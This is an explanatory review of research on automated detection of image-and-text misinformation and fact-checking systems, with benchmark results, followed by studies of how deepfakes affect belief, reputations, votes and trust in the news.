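In a trial, 80 participants choosing among the four categories were right only 38% of the time. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, had a macro-F1 of 48.8% when it answered in one step, and 61.5% when it had to check the text, the picture and the match between them in turn, with access to Wikipedia.

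HAMMER, trained on DGM4, scored 44.1 on MMFakeBench. After further training on 1,000 MMFakeBench examples, its score there rose to 72.4, but its score on DGM4 fell from 83.2 to 63.2. It had apparently learned patterns specific to one dataset, and learning the new ones partly overwrote the old.

### 3,375 experiments

Sharma and Patil ran the largest recent comparison of designs. They tried all 225 combinations of five picture encoders, five text encoders, the three levels of fusion and three kinds of final classifier. They trained each design separately on three collections, for 675 results. They then tested every trained program once without the text and once without the picture (1,350 more results), and on the two collections it had not trained on (another 1,350).

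Besides MMFakeBench, they used two datasets from other teams. *MiRAGeNews* (Huang, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) pairs real *New York Times* photographs and captions with fakes in which GPT-4 wrote a misleading caption and Midjourney illustrated it. *VLDBench* (Raza, Vayani and colleagues, 2025) contains 31,339 news articles with pictures. GPT-4o labeled each article as likely or unlikely to contain disinformation, and experts reviewed the labels.

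The main measure was macro-precision, which averages how often the program is right when it answers "fake" and how often it is right when it answers "real". Early fusion scored highest at 76.0%, compared with 74.2% for mid fusion and 74.1% for late fusion. However, the averages for each final classifier across the three collections suggest that early fusion's lead is less general.

| Final classifier | Early | Mid | Late |
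|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.6% | 77.0% | 76.7% |
| XGBoost | 77.0% | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| Random forest | 75.5% | 69.6% | 69.6% |

Early fusion's lead comes from the random forest, which Sharma and Patil advise against because it did worst overall. Without that classifier, mid fusion would be ahead by about a quarter of a point. They recommend early fusion with either of the other two classifiers, but with logistic regression, early fusion was behind mid fusion on all three collections.

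Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so with early fusion it can only add the picture's contribution to the text's. XGBoost builds decision trees, which can combine a condition on the text with a condition on the picture. Early fusion improved XGBoost's results by only about one point, so it either found few useful combinations or did not need them.

The level of fusion mattered much less than the picture encoder. Switching the picture encoder changed macro-precision by 7.5 points on average, compared with 5.3 for the final classifier, 2.0 for the text encoder and 1.9 for the level of fusion. The best picture encoders were SigLIP and CLIP, which were trained on pictures paired with text.

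### Does the picture matter more?

Removing the picture lowered macro-precision by 13.4 points on average, and removing the text lowered it by 4.8. Sharma and Patil conclude that the benefit of combining channels usually comes from visual evidence that is hard to replace. But on posts used to test stance models, the text alone was much more useful than the picture alone. The result may depend on the collections and on how the channels were removed.

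In the removal test, programs trained on both words and pictures lost one channel only at test time. A program that has learned to rely on the picture then gets input unlike anything in its training. On MiRAGeNews, accuracy without the picture fell to about 62%. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on captions alone, and it was right 83.2% of the time on similar material. The two tests used different encoders and different test pairs, but the 21-point gap suggests that the captions hold much more evidence than the removal test implies. Training a separate program on each channel would have been a fairer comparison.

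On VLDBench, removing the text lowered the score by only 1.4 points, while removing the picture lowered it by 9.0. But the text encoder had received little more than the first sentence or two of each article, because Sharma and Patil capped the text at a length of 64, presumably counted in words or parts of words, and the articles average about 1,169 words. In tests by Raza and colleagues, a small language model that was given only the text and had not been trained on the collection was 70.3% accurate, above the average of about 65% for Sharma and Patil's early fusion of text and picture.

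Raza and colleagues report that adding pictures improves accuracy, but some of their comparisons are uneven. Their best vision model has 11 billion parameters, while its text-only counterpart has 1 billion.

The cap hardly affects MMFakeBench, where the texts average about 13 to 16 words. The two losses were closest there, at 9.6 points without the picture and 6.6 without the text. That is probably the best estimate of the three, and it still suggests the picture matters more, but the way the collection was put together could also explain the difference.

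### False claims or AI-made pictures?

In MiRAGeNews, the picture and caption in each pair are either both real or both generated. A program can therefore classify a pair correctly by recognising Midjourney's pictures, without reading the caption or knowing anything about the news. Huang and colleagues' picture-only classifier was 98.0% accurate, and adding the text raised this only to 98.4%. The collection has no generated pictures with true captions and no genuine photographs with false ones, so a high score doesn't show that a classifier can handle either case.

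MMFakeBench has the same weakness in a milder form. All its generated pictures appear in fake examples, so a classifier can raise its score by detecting generated pictures, but this doesn't catch the many fakes that contain genuine photographs.

VLDBench differs in that its pictures come from published news articles. GPT-4o rated 57.1% of the articles as likely disinformation, although the sources include the *Financial Times*, CNN and *The New York Times*. It is hard to believe that more than half of such articles contain deliberate falsehoods, so the labels more plausibly reflect a slanted or emotional style. Agreement between GPT-4o and the reviewers doesn't show whether the articles are false.

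If the programs mostly recognise generated pictures, training on one collection that contains them should help somewhat on the other, but not on VLDBench. The results in the table fit that pattern. They are average AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on MMFakeBench | Tested on MiRAGeNews | Tested on VLDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| MiRAGeNews | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
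| VLDBench | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The pattern doesn't prove the point, since MMFakeBench and MiRAGeNews both also use short captions instead of articles and contain text written by OpenAI's models. But none of these shared features has to do with whether a claim is true. CLIP's strong performance as an encoder also fits, because detectors of AI-made pictures often use CLIP.

Macro-precision fell by 8 to 36 points when programs were tested on a different collection from the one they were trained on. The drop was smallest from MMFakeBench to VLDBench, but performance there was still poor. Programs trained on MMFakeBench scored 54.5% on VLDBench, and even those trained on VLDBench itself reached only about 63%, so there was little room to fall.

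A better test would pair both true and false statements with both genuine and generated pictures, so that a classifier could no longer succeed just by recognising generated pictures. Rothermel and colleagues rewrote false claims as true ones and kept each claim's original picture, so their true claims would help in building such a test.

There is some evidence that combining text and picture classifiers improves accuracy. When Huang and colleagues tested their programs on pictures and news outlets that were not in the training data, the picture-only classifier was 77.1% accurate, the text-only one 75.5%, and the combination, which simply averaged the two results, 83.7%. Combining them makes a program better at spotting generated material, because one classifier may catch a pair that the other misses, but it still doesn't check the caption's claims.

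### What frozen encoders cannot show

Sharma and Patil kept all their encoders frozen and trained only the small classifiers on top. This made it practical to run 3,375 experiments and kept the comparisons controlled. But each classifier received a fixed summary, or embedding, of the picture and another of the text, and neither could change in light of the other. If the picture's embedding doesn't record that a face is smiling, no later step can detect that the smile conflicts with a caption that says "mourn".

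The study therefore didn't test cross-attention with trainable encoders, as Sharma and Patil acknowledge. It also can't show that text encoders matter little in general, because training might improve them more than it improves picture encoders. Sharma and Patil did not run Hessel and Lee's replacement test, so nobody knows how much their programs used the relation between words and picture. Removing a channel doesn't measure this, since a program that only adds the separate contributions of the words and the picture also loses accuracy when one is removed.

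Trainable cross-attention may not do better on new material. After training on MiRAGeNews, HAMMER was 99.4% accurate on familiar kinds of pairs but 82.3% accurate on unfamiliar ones, slightly below the 83.7% that Huang and colleagues got by averaging two frozen-encoder classifiers.

More training also wouldn't help with the collapsed bridge in Murmansk, because the false caption fits the picture and neither shows the true date. A program needs outside evidence to find the date, so other systems search the web.

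## Checking the claim against outside evidence

The photograph's date alone exposed the false caption on the Murmansk bridge. Checking many posts takes more than one outside fact, and the checker first has to work out which facts to look for. For example, one post claimed to show a "Muslim congresswoman" at an al-Qaeda training camp, but the date of its photograph means little until the checker compares it with a second fact.

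### From a post to a verdict

The checker first restates the post as a sentence that evidence could contradict, such as "This photograph shows a Muslim member of the US Congress training at an al-Qaeda camp." Posts often use slang or sarcasm and leave out names, so the restated claim is also a better search query than the original text. The system that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran on this example uses the vision-language model Gemma 3 to restate the post.

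Next, the checker lists who, what, where, when and why, along with any words inside the picture and a plain description of what it shows. The checker then searches for whatever is missing from the list. Here, the missing details are which congresswoman the poster meant and when the photograph was taken.

The checker then runs a text search on the woman's likely name to find pages about her, and a reverse image search to find pages about the photograph. After discarding unreliable sources, the checker compares the rest with the claim. The woman was born in 1982 and the photograph dates from 1978, so she cannot be in it.

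The verdict should give its reason: "False. The photograph dates from 1978, four years before the birth of the congresswoman the post appears to mean." A careful checker would add that al-Qaeda did not exist until 1988, which is a stronger reason because it holds whichever congresswoman the poster had in mind. Neither reason shows who the woman in the photograph is or where she was, so the checker shouldn't guess.

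Automated systems follow much the same steps but organise them differently. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) describes DEFAME, a well-known open-source system. DEFAME plans which tools to use, such as web search, reverse image search or a tool that estimates a picture's location, and then runs them. It summarises and analyses the results, judges the claim and justifies its judgment. If it lacks enough evidence, it can return to planning up to three times.

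*RAMA* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between one model that searches and three that judge. The first writes search queries and condenses the top ten results for each into a short summary. The other three each compare the picture and caption with the summary, and the majority decides. The full system judged 91% of 1,000 captioned pictures correctly.

With the search summary, one of the judges caught 87.4% of the false captions, up from 63.6% without it. But judging by the published scores, it also wrongly flagged about 24% of the accurate captions, up from about 11%. The false alarms probably rose because two honest accounts of an event often differ in small ways, and a model told to look for conflicts can mistake such a difference for a contradiction.

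One of the three judges may also answer "unknown", which the system counts as "false". This is convenient for a test with two labels, but it would be a bad rule for publishing verdicts, because the system would label an accurate report false if nobody else had covered it yet.

### Choosing the sources

Papadopoulos and colleagues built the X-POSE collection to train and test such systems. Google's text and image searches returned 44,559 usable pages for its 5,704 posts, which shows how much there is to sort through after a search. The team removed 6,366 social media pages, partly because some could contain the Community Note with the answer. Removing them also discards some primary evidence that a human checker would want to keep, such as the photographer's first upload.

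The team also removed 1,404 pages from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, considers unreliable. About half of the remaining pages came from outlets the website had not rated. The filter still helped a little, raising the macro-F1 of the team's program from 61.4% to 63.1%.

A relevant page may contain only one relevant sentence, so the team had a second model copy out the passages relevant to each claim, typically about 60 words long. The program's score fell to 58.9% when it received an embedding of each whole article instead, and to 60.3% when it received summaries. That makes sense if the decisive detail is a single year, which is easy to lose when a model summarizes 1,000 words. For 919 posts, about one in six, the search found no relevant passage.

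Almost half of the pages appeared after the post, so somebody checking a new rumour could not have used them. Limiting the program to earlier pages lowered its score only to 62.2%. This is encouraging, and it fits the kind of post in the collection, since an old photograph has usually been published before anyone misuses it.

### How well it works on ordinary posts

X-POSE takes its labels from Community Notes on posts from 2017 to 2025. A post counts as misinformation if a note with trustworthy sources said it contained an error or lacked important context (2,823 posts), and as accurate if such a note said it was correct (2,881). Papadopoulos and colleagues left out posts with edited or AI-generated pictures to focus on real pictures with false descriptions. That type made up about 60% of the images in Chrysidis and colleagues' count of annotated posts, so the results below don't cover the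 other 40%.

Their program, TRENT, makes three comparisons with cross-attention: the post's text with the evidence, the post's picture with the evidence, and the text with the picture. For each comparison, it passes four things to the final classifier: the two embeddings, z₁ and z₂, the size of the difference between them, and their product, number by number:

[z₁ ; z₂ ; |z₁ − z₂| ; z₁ × z₂]

If one number in the post's embedding is 0.9 and the corresponding number in the evidence's embedding is 0.8, the difference is 0.1 and the product is 0.72, which suggests agreement. If the evidence's number were −0.7 instead, the difference would be 1.6 and the product −0.63. A classifier that only adds cannot calculate these quantities from the two embeddings, so TRENT calculates them in advance. Replacing the four parts with the plain embeddings lowered performance by 2.7 points.

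On 557 test posts, TRENT had a macro-F1 of 63.1%, where guessing would score about 50%. The best of nine general vision-language models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 61.3% when given the same passages, and GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 57%. TRENT had trained on 4,588 similar posts, unlike the general models, and the commercial models were not their makers' strongest. An older specialised program, RED-DOT, scored 61.6%. With 557 posts, these scores are uncertain by about 4 points either way, so TRENT's lead over its best rivals is too small to prove that its design is better. Its speed is a clearer advantage, because once the evidence was ready, it judged all the posts in under a second, while Gemini 3 Flash took 56 minutes.

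Papadopoulos and colleagues also measured how much each kind of evidence contributed. The table's last two columns cover only posts with notes that at least 80% or 90% of raters found helpful, so the labels in those columns are more reliable.

| What TRENT received | All 557 posts | 200 posts, 80% agreement | 120 posts, 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 59.2% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| The post and evidence from the text search | 61.8% | 61.5% | 64.0% |
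| The post and evidence from the image search | 59.5% | 66.1% | 68.3% |
| The post and both kinds of evidence | 63.1% | 67.4% | 70.8% |
| Both kinds of evidence, but not the post's picture | 57.6% | 58.4% | 58.3% |

Evidence from the image search mattered more than evidence from the text search in the last two columns but not in the first, a difference the team's summary omits when it concludes that image evidence matters more. On the full set, the image search alone added almost nothing. On the clearest posts, it provided nearly all the gain, and the text search added very little. Raters probably agree most easily about posts where somebody has shown that a photograph is old or from another place, which an image search can reveal. Where raters disagree, the argument is more often about what the words mean. The high-agreement groups are small, though, and the gap between the two searches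 among the 120 clearest posts amounts to about five posts.

The first row is more troubling because TRENT scored 59.2% with no evidence, so most of its advantage over guessing came from the post itself. A post alone can't show a program that a photograph dates from 1978. TRENT must have learned which subjects, styles and kinds of picture tend to attract critical notes, and those patterns will change. When the team trained it on older posts and tested it on posts from early 2025, using only earlier evidence, it scored 60.1%.

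Removing the post's picture hurt TRENT's performance more than removing all the evidence. This supports the view that a post's words and picture have to be judged together, but it doesn't show how TRENT uses the picture. It could be comparing a photograph with the description in an article, or it could have learned that screenshots of headlines are more often misleading than family photographs.

### A test that adds new claims every quarter

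Community Notes volunteers decide what X-POSE contains. VeriTaS, whose four questions and integrity score came up at the start, relies on professional fact-checkers instead. Rothermel and colleagues built it with an automated process in seven stages:

1. Collect fact-checks that publishers have marked up in a standard format. There were about 398,000 from 2016 to March 2026.
2. Keep only those from credible fact-checking organisations.
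3. Download the full articles.
4. Find the original posts, with their pictures and videos. This removed more than half of the articles that reached this stage.
5. Rewrite each claim as a clear sentence that doesn't give away the verdict.
6. Turn the fact-checker's rating into scores from −1 to +1. Four language models read the article and score the claim, and the process takes their average and drops claims on which they differ too much.
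7. Rewrite some false claims so that they are true, to balance the collection.

The collection contains 25,000 claims in 54 languages, with 1,000 for each quarter from the start of 2020 to March 2026. Half of each quarter's claims are acceptable as presented and half are not. The claims include 8,692 images and 5,334 videos, and 39% are in English. Human reviewers found problems, mostly missing media, in about 5% of the claims they checked. Each new quarter costs about $660 to produce, and the team has promised updates until at least the end of 2028.

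The main measure is the mean squared error:

error = average of (predicted score − correct score)²

If the correct score is −1 and a model answers −1, the error is 0. If it answers 0, for "not enough information", the error is 1, and if it answers +1, the error is 4. Always answering 0 would give an error of at most 1. Rothermel and colleagues propose 0.1 as an acceptable average, which is equivalent to completely reversing one claim in 40 and getting the rest exactly right. They chose this figure by judgment rather than deriving it, and a newspaper might reasonably want fewer reversals.

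Eight models assessed the claims from January to March 2026, which were newer than any of their training data. Each model answered once from memory and once with a web search that excluded pages published after the claim. The table also gives the share of claims each model correctly classified as acceptable, unacceptable or uncertain.

| Model | Error from memory | Error with search | Correct from memory | Correct with search |
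|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.28 | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 69.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.39 | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 45.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.86 | 44.2% | 50.2% |

Search cut the error of most of the newer models by half or more. The lowest error, 0.18, is about what a model would get by completely reversing one answer in 22 and getting the rest exactly right. That is nearly twice the proposed limit, although models released since would probably do better. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick gained little or nothing from search, so web access doesn't help a model that searches badly or misreads what it finds.

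Answering from memory, Gemini 3 Flash was 19 percentage points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6, but its squared error was larger. Claude evidently gave more cautious scores, near 0, when it did not know, which lowers squared error. Squared error seems the better guide for a fact-checker, because a confident mistake can do more harm than leaving a question open.

Several models were also much too ready to call a claim false. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 0.05 on unacceptable claims and 1.21 on acceptable ones. With search, its error on acceptable claims fell to 0.64, still far higher than the 0.13 on unacceptable ones. This bias does less harm in VeriTaS, where half the claims are acceptable, than it would in an ordinary feed, where most posts probably are. Claude Opus 4.6 with search had similar errors on the two groups (0.16 and 0.20).

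Video was the hardest material for six of the eight models, both with and without search. Only the two Gemini models could process a whole video. The others got five still frames and a transcript, which can easily miss the moment that matters. But Claude's error on videos was 0.21 with search, lower than either Gemini model's, so being unable to see the whole clip was evidently not the main difficulty. Videos may be harder to trace to their source.

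The specialised systems did worse than the same models with an ordinary search tool. DEFAME had an error of 0.28 when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.18 for Claude with a search tool. Rothermel and two of his colleagues also helped build DEFAME, so they had no reason to make it look bad. Another system, Loki, had errors between 1.1 and 1.6, worse than always answering "not enough information". With Claude, its error was 0.08 on unacceptable claims and 3.20 on acceptable ones, so it must have called nearly everything false. A fixed procedure written for weaker models may make stronger ones less accurate.

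VeriTaS scores only the verdict, so a model that misreads an article but still reaches the right answer gets full marks. Rothermel and colleagues list scoring the evidence as future work. The reasons matter to readers at least as much as the verdict, because they are the only part that someone who distrusts the checker can verify.

### What a model already knows

Before VeriTaS, most tests of this kind were fixed collections of old claims, and the fact-checks were often in the models' training data. Rothermel and colleagues measured the effect by testing models without search on claims from all 25 quarters. Every model's error was higher on claims from after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The average rose from about 0.6 to above 0.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from about 0.3 to over 0.7. Error also rose on claims with no pictures or videos, so the growing share of videos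 can't explain the increase.

Some new claims can be checked against older facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 901 English-language claims published between October and December 2025. One was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. A model whose training data ended earlier could not have seen this claim, but if the data included his birth year, 2006, and the minimum age for senators, 30, the model could work out that he would be too young to take the seat. Another claim was that an English town had cancelled its fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which Scarborough did in 2022.

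To estimate how common this is, the team had six models write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared the evidence in it with that in the professional fact-checker's article. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims passed all three similarity tests. The highest figure was for Qwen 3.5, whose training cutoff is not public, so its training data may include some of the articles. The four models with known cutoffs ranged from 17% to 23%.

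The six models then checked all the claims with DEFAME and a web search. Every model did worse on the claims it could not have checked from memory, by up to 11.3 points of macro-F1, though the drops for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on the familiar claims and GPT-5.2 ranked first on the others.

He and colleagues treat the familiar claims as contaminated, which is fair if the aim is to measure searching. But knowing that senators must be at least 30 is part of being a good fact-checker. Claims about well-known laws and old news may also be easier to search for because more pages cover them, which would widen the gap even if memory played no part.

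On the 154 claims that none of the models could have checked from memory, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best macro-F1, at 55.9%. This test has three labels ("supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence"), so the score is further above guessing than a comparison with TRENT's score suggests. Only 19 of the claims were "supported", but they determine a third of the score, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even so, a model's record on well-documented claims is clearly a poor guide to how well it will judge a new rumour on the first day.

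### Adding a forensic detector

*Fact or Fake?* found that giving a fact-checking system a forensic detector to spot fake pictures made its results worse.

The system in the experiment works in two stages. In the first, a language model examines the text and the picture separately, picking one tool after another, such as web search, image description or a check of names and dates. The program gives each chain of steps two scores, one for how varied and coherent it is and one for how strongly its evidence points one way. It extends the promising chains and stops when both scores are high enough. In the second stage, two language models, one acting as a sceptic and the other as a supporter, argue over the evidence, and a third model decides. For the comparison, the researchers added a detector's verdict of "real" or "fake", with its confidence, to the evidence.

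| System | F1 on MMFakeBench | F1 on DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five detectors alone | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fact-checking system with a detector | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Fact-checking system without a detector | 0.81 | 0.55 |

One face swap shows how the harm came about. The detector confidently rated the altered picture as real, and the system then stopped examining it. Both debaters cited the detector along with accurate articles about the event, and the judge called the pair real.

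*Fact or Fake?* concludes that verification depends on meaning and outside evidence, and that detectors should be optional hints at most. This is right for most misinformation, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the scores suggest.

The researchers scored the detectors on whether the whole pair of picture and text was false, but the detectors judge only whether the picture is genuine. Most of the false pairs in MMFakeBench have false text or text that doesn't match the picture, and a detector that correctly passes a genuine photograph with a false caption is marked wrong.

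The detectors' own scores are also puzzling. One of them, FatFormer, has an accuracy of 79% and an average recall of 53% over the two labels. If 30% of the pairs were true, as in the full collection, the highest accuracy possible with that recall would be about 72%. The detectors seem to have been tested on a different mix of true and false pairs.

The DGM4 files contained evidence that the detectors missed. HAMMER, which was trained on DGM4, was good at spotting its altered pictures. The five detectors in the experiment were trained on other kinds of fakes, and none was more than 51% accurate. Web search doesn't help much with these alterations either, because no article will mention that someone changed a minister's smile to a scowl. That is probably why even the better system scored only 0.55.

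Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MM-VeriAgent*, got the opposite result on MMFakeBench. They trained a small vision-language model to choose among nine tools and decide when to stop, rewarding it for correct answers and for citing the right evidence. Four of the tools examine the picture. Without them, F1 for separating real from fake pairs fell from 85.1% to 82.6%, and accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.2%. The drop in accuracy amounts to only ten of the 1,000 test pairs, so the four tools helped only slightly.

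The two experiments differ in how the researchers chose the detectors. Li and colleagues first tried each candidate on 600 examples from MMFakeBench's training data and kept only those that beat a general model, GPT-5-mini, which was right 66% of the time. The best detector was right 94% of the time, and one they rejected was right 31% of the time. The chosen detectors therefore suit MMFakeBench's fakes, and their advantage might vanish with pictures from a new generator. Detectors that recognise generated pictures also have an easy advantage on MMFakeBench, because all its generated pictures belong to fake pairs.

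Before training, the small model correctly named the type of falsehood in 34.3% of cases with no tools and in only 26.0% with all nine. After training, it reached 70.4%. A model that has not learned to interpret a tool's results can do worse with more tools, which is consistent with the other system's error on the face swap.

A clean result from a detector is usually weak evidence that a clip is genuine. The best published detector on recent political clips caught 39% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine clips, so it passed 61% of the fakes and 95% of the genuine clips. A clean result from it multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 61 / 95, or about 0.64, which lowers a 50% chance of being fake only to 39%. The judge in the face swap case treated "real" as strong evidence, but a result like that should have changed its estimate only slightly.

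### When the recording is the claim

A detector's finding should count for much more when the claim depends on the file itself. If a clip of a minister admitting to a bribe is a deepfake, the claim that the minister admits it on video is false, but the minister may still have taken the bribe. The table shows how much the claim depends on the file in four cases.

| The claim | What follows if the file is fake | What could settle it |
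|---|---|---|
| The minister said this on video | The claim is false, unless another recording exists | The full recording, the broadcaster's archive, footage from another camera |
| The minister said this | The claim loses this piece of evidence | A transcript, witnesses, a record of where the minister was |
| This picture shows today's flood | The picture is not a record of the flood, though there may have been one | Local reports, weather data, other pictures |
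| There was a flood today | Very little | Local reports, weather data |

For the first kind of claim, the checker should run both tests, usually starting with the evidence search, because most public speeches leave other traces. If a head of government had announced a limit on how many flights people may take, newspapers and broadcasters would have reported it within hours, so finding no reports after a proper search is strong evidence against the clip. A matching clip from another camera is strong evidence that the speech is real. Either result is stronger evidence than a detector's score.

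Searching for other reports is much less useful when a clip is presented as a private conversation or a leaked phone call. Because nobody else was there, one would expect to find no reports whether the clip is genuine or not. Detectors matter most in these cases, as do the questions of who first posted the clip and whether that person can supply the original file. However, these files are also the most likely to be short, compressed and hard to test.

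If several detectors flag the clip and its source can't produce an original, a checker can fairly write that the recording is probably fake and that there is no good evidence that the minister admitted taking a bribe. Whether the minister took one is a separate question, and the checker would need bank records or witnesses to answer it.

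## What fakes do to belief and what corrections achieve

We can show that the minister's confession is probably a deepfake without knowing how much harm the clip has done. Some viewers will have believed it. Others may have doubted it but still think less of the minister, trust the news less or plan to vote differently. These effects need separate tests because a fake can cause one without the others.

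### The same lie as video, sound and text

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, reports the most direct test of whether video deceives more people than text. In autumn 2020, they showed a representative sample of 5,724 Americans a Facebook-style feed of real news about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. Others included an ordinary attack advert or nothing extra.

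The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, an article from Lucas's university, WashU. The video also lowered people's opinion of Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or the attack advert did. If the six groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between any two is 4 to 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage for video, but not one of 10 points.

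The same respondents then tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Only 21% recognised a dull fake in which Hillary Clinton criticised an opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised one in which Donald Trump resigned before the election. People apparently find it hard to believe fakes that would cause a scandal.

*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) reports a similar result for homemade deepfakes, which planted false memories of invented scandals among 443 participants but were not consistently more effective than plain text. One reason may be that a video gives viewers more to judge. Groh and Sankaranarayanan (2024) found that people are better at telling real speeches from fabricated ones when they can see and hear the speaker than when they read a transcript.

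In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal badly damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Videos made with simple editing did as much harm as those made with AI. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 studies, found the early research inconclusive, partly because many experiments did not compare deepfakes with text or another kind of fake.

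*How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart, 2025) reports two experiments, with 874 and 733 participants, on genuine pictures with false descriptions. The pictures made the posts no more credible than text alone, but endorsement by other users did affect their credibility.

### Thinking worse of someone without believing the clip

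Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians one of four posts based on a real interview in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, discussed Christian values in Europe. One group saw the interview with an accurate caption. A second saw the same video with a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. A third saw a "cheapfake", in which the researchers spliced in sound from other interviews, and a fourth saw a deepfake with a voice imitator and altered lip movements. The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

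| Post | The post is credible | She favours Christian refugees | She has integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine video, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine video, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The paper prints 2.37 for the deepfake's credibility, but the differences it reports between the groups all imply 2.73.)

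People found the deepfake the least credible of the four, yet it damaged their view of her integrity the most. It also raised belief in the false claim by about half a point, and the cheapfake raised it at least as much. Belief also rose with the false caption, but the increase was too small for a sample of this size to confirm. Three other false statements, about the EU in general, gained no support in any group.

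*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a longer experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues, with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one showed a moderate Christian Democrat, Sybrand Buma, attacking immigrants. Most viewers doubted the videos, but their opinion of both politicians still fell. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, since opponents already had a low opinion of them. By the end of the week, the drop had mostly disappeared.

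The viewers did not adopt the views the fakes expressed. For example, no group of Americans came to support the riot. Dobber similarly found in *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes?*, a study of 278 participants, that a deepfake lowered opinions of a politician but not of his party.

### Votes and trust in the news

In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, some deepfakes reduced survey participants' stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. That is a large effect, but it is the highest figure from several fakes, and none of the experiments described here recorded actual votes.

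A rough calculation helps in judging whether a fake could affect an election:

votes changed = voters who see it × share who change their vote × share of the effect left on polling day

Suppose 200,000 voters see a clip, 2% of them change their minds, and a quarter of that effect remains when they vote. The clip then changes 1,000 votes, which could decide a race with a 500-vote margin but would be negligible in one with a 100,000-vote margin. Of these factors, a propagandist can most easily control how much of the effect remains, by releasing the clip the evening before the vote.

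The evidence on trust is thinner. In an experiment with 2,005 people, researchers used a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama and cut the ending that reveals the trick. The video did not mislead participants, but it left many unsure whether it was genuine, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. It is hard to tell which came first, because people who already distrust the news may also be quicker to feel unsure about a video.

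### Items that nobody takes for real

Deception rates don't measure the influence of openly artificial items such as the Lego-style cartoons. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* reports that most political deepfakes in a Purdue University database were also made for purposes other than deception, such as satire or advocacy. A cartoon or meme can still change how people feel about its target, or lead them to accept the claim the joke implies.

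The experimental evidence for this is indirect. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, told participants that a video was a deepfake before they watched it. In two experiments, the video showed an invented local official appearing to admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. In a third, an invented vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Of the warned participants who said they believed the video was a deepfake, 45% to 54% still judged the person guilty because of what it showed.

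Clark and Lewandowsky concede that their participants may have treated the video as part of a story, just as people watching a film can call a character guilty without thinking the film is real. This makes the result weaker evidence about deepfakes of real people but rather more relevant to cartoons, which also work as stories. However, nearly everyone already has an opinion of Trump. Viewers who enjoy a cartoon about him probably dislike him already, so, as with Pelosi and Buma, their opinion can't fall much further.

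### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help people who have done something wrong. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit someone gets from dismissing genuine evidence as fake. According to the Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, their theory is that such denials become more believable as the public learns more about realistic deepfakes.

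In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as fake, in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. They used real scandals in which four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Participants read about a scandal or, in two of the experiments, watched a video of it. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version of the reply stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

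The researchers combined four questions, such as whether the participant would vote for the politician, into a measure of support. The table shows how much each reply raised support compared with no reply, in standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary). An effect of 0.1 is small and 0.2 is medium.

| How participants learned of the scandal | Nobody can know what is true | Opponents are to blame |
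|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
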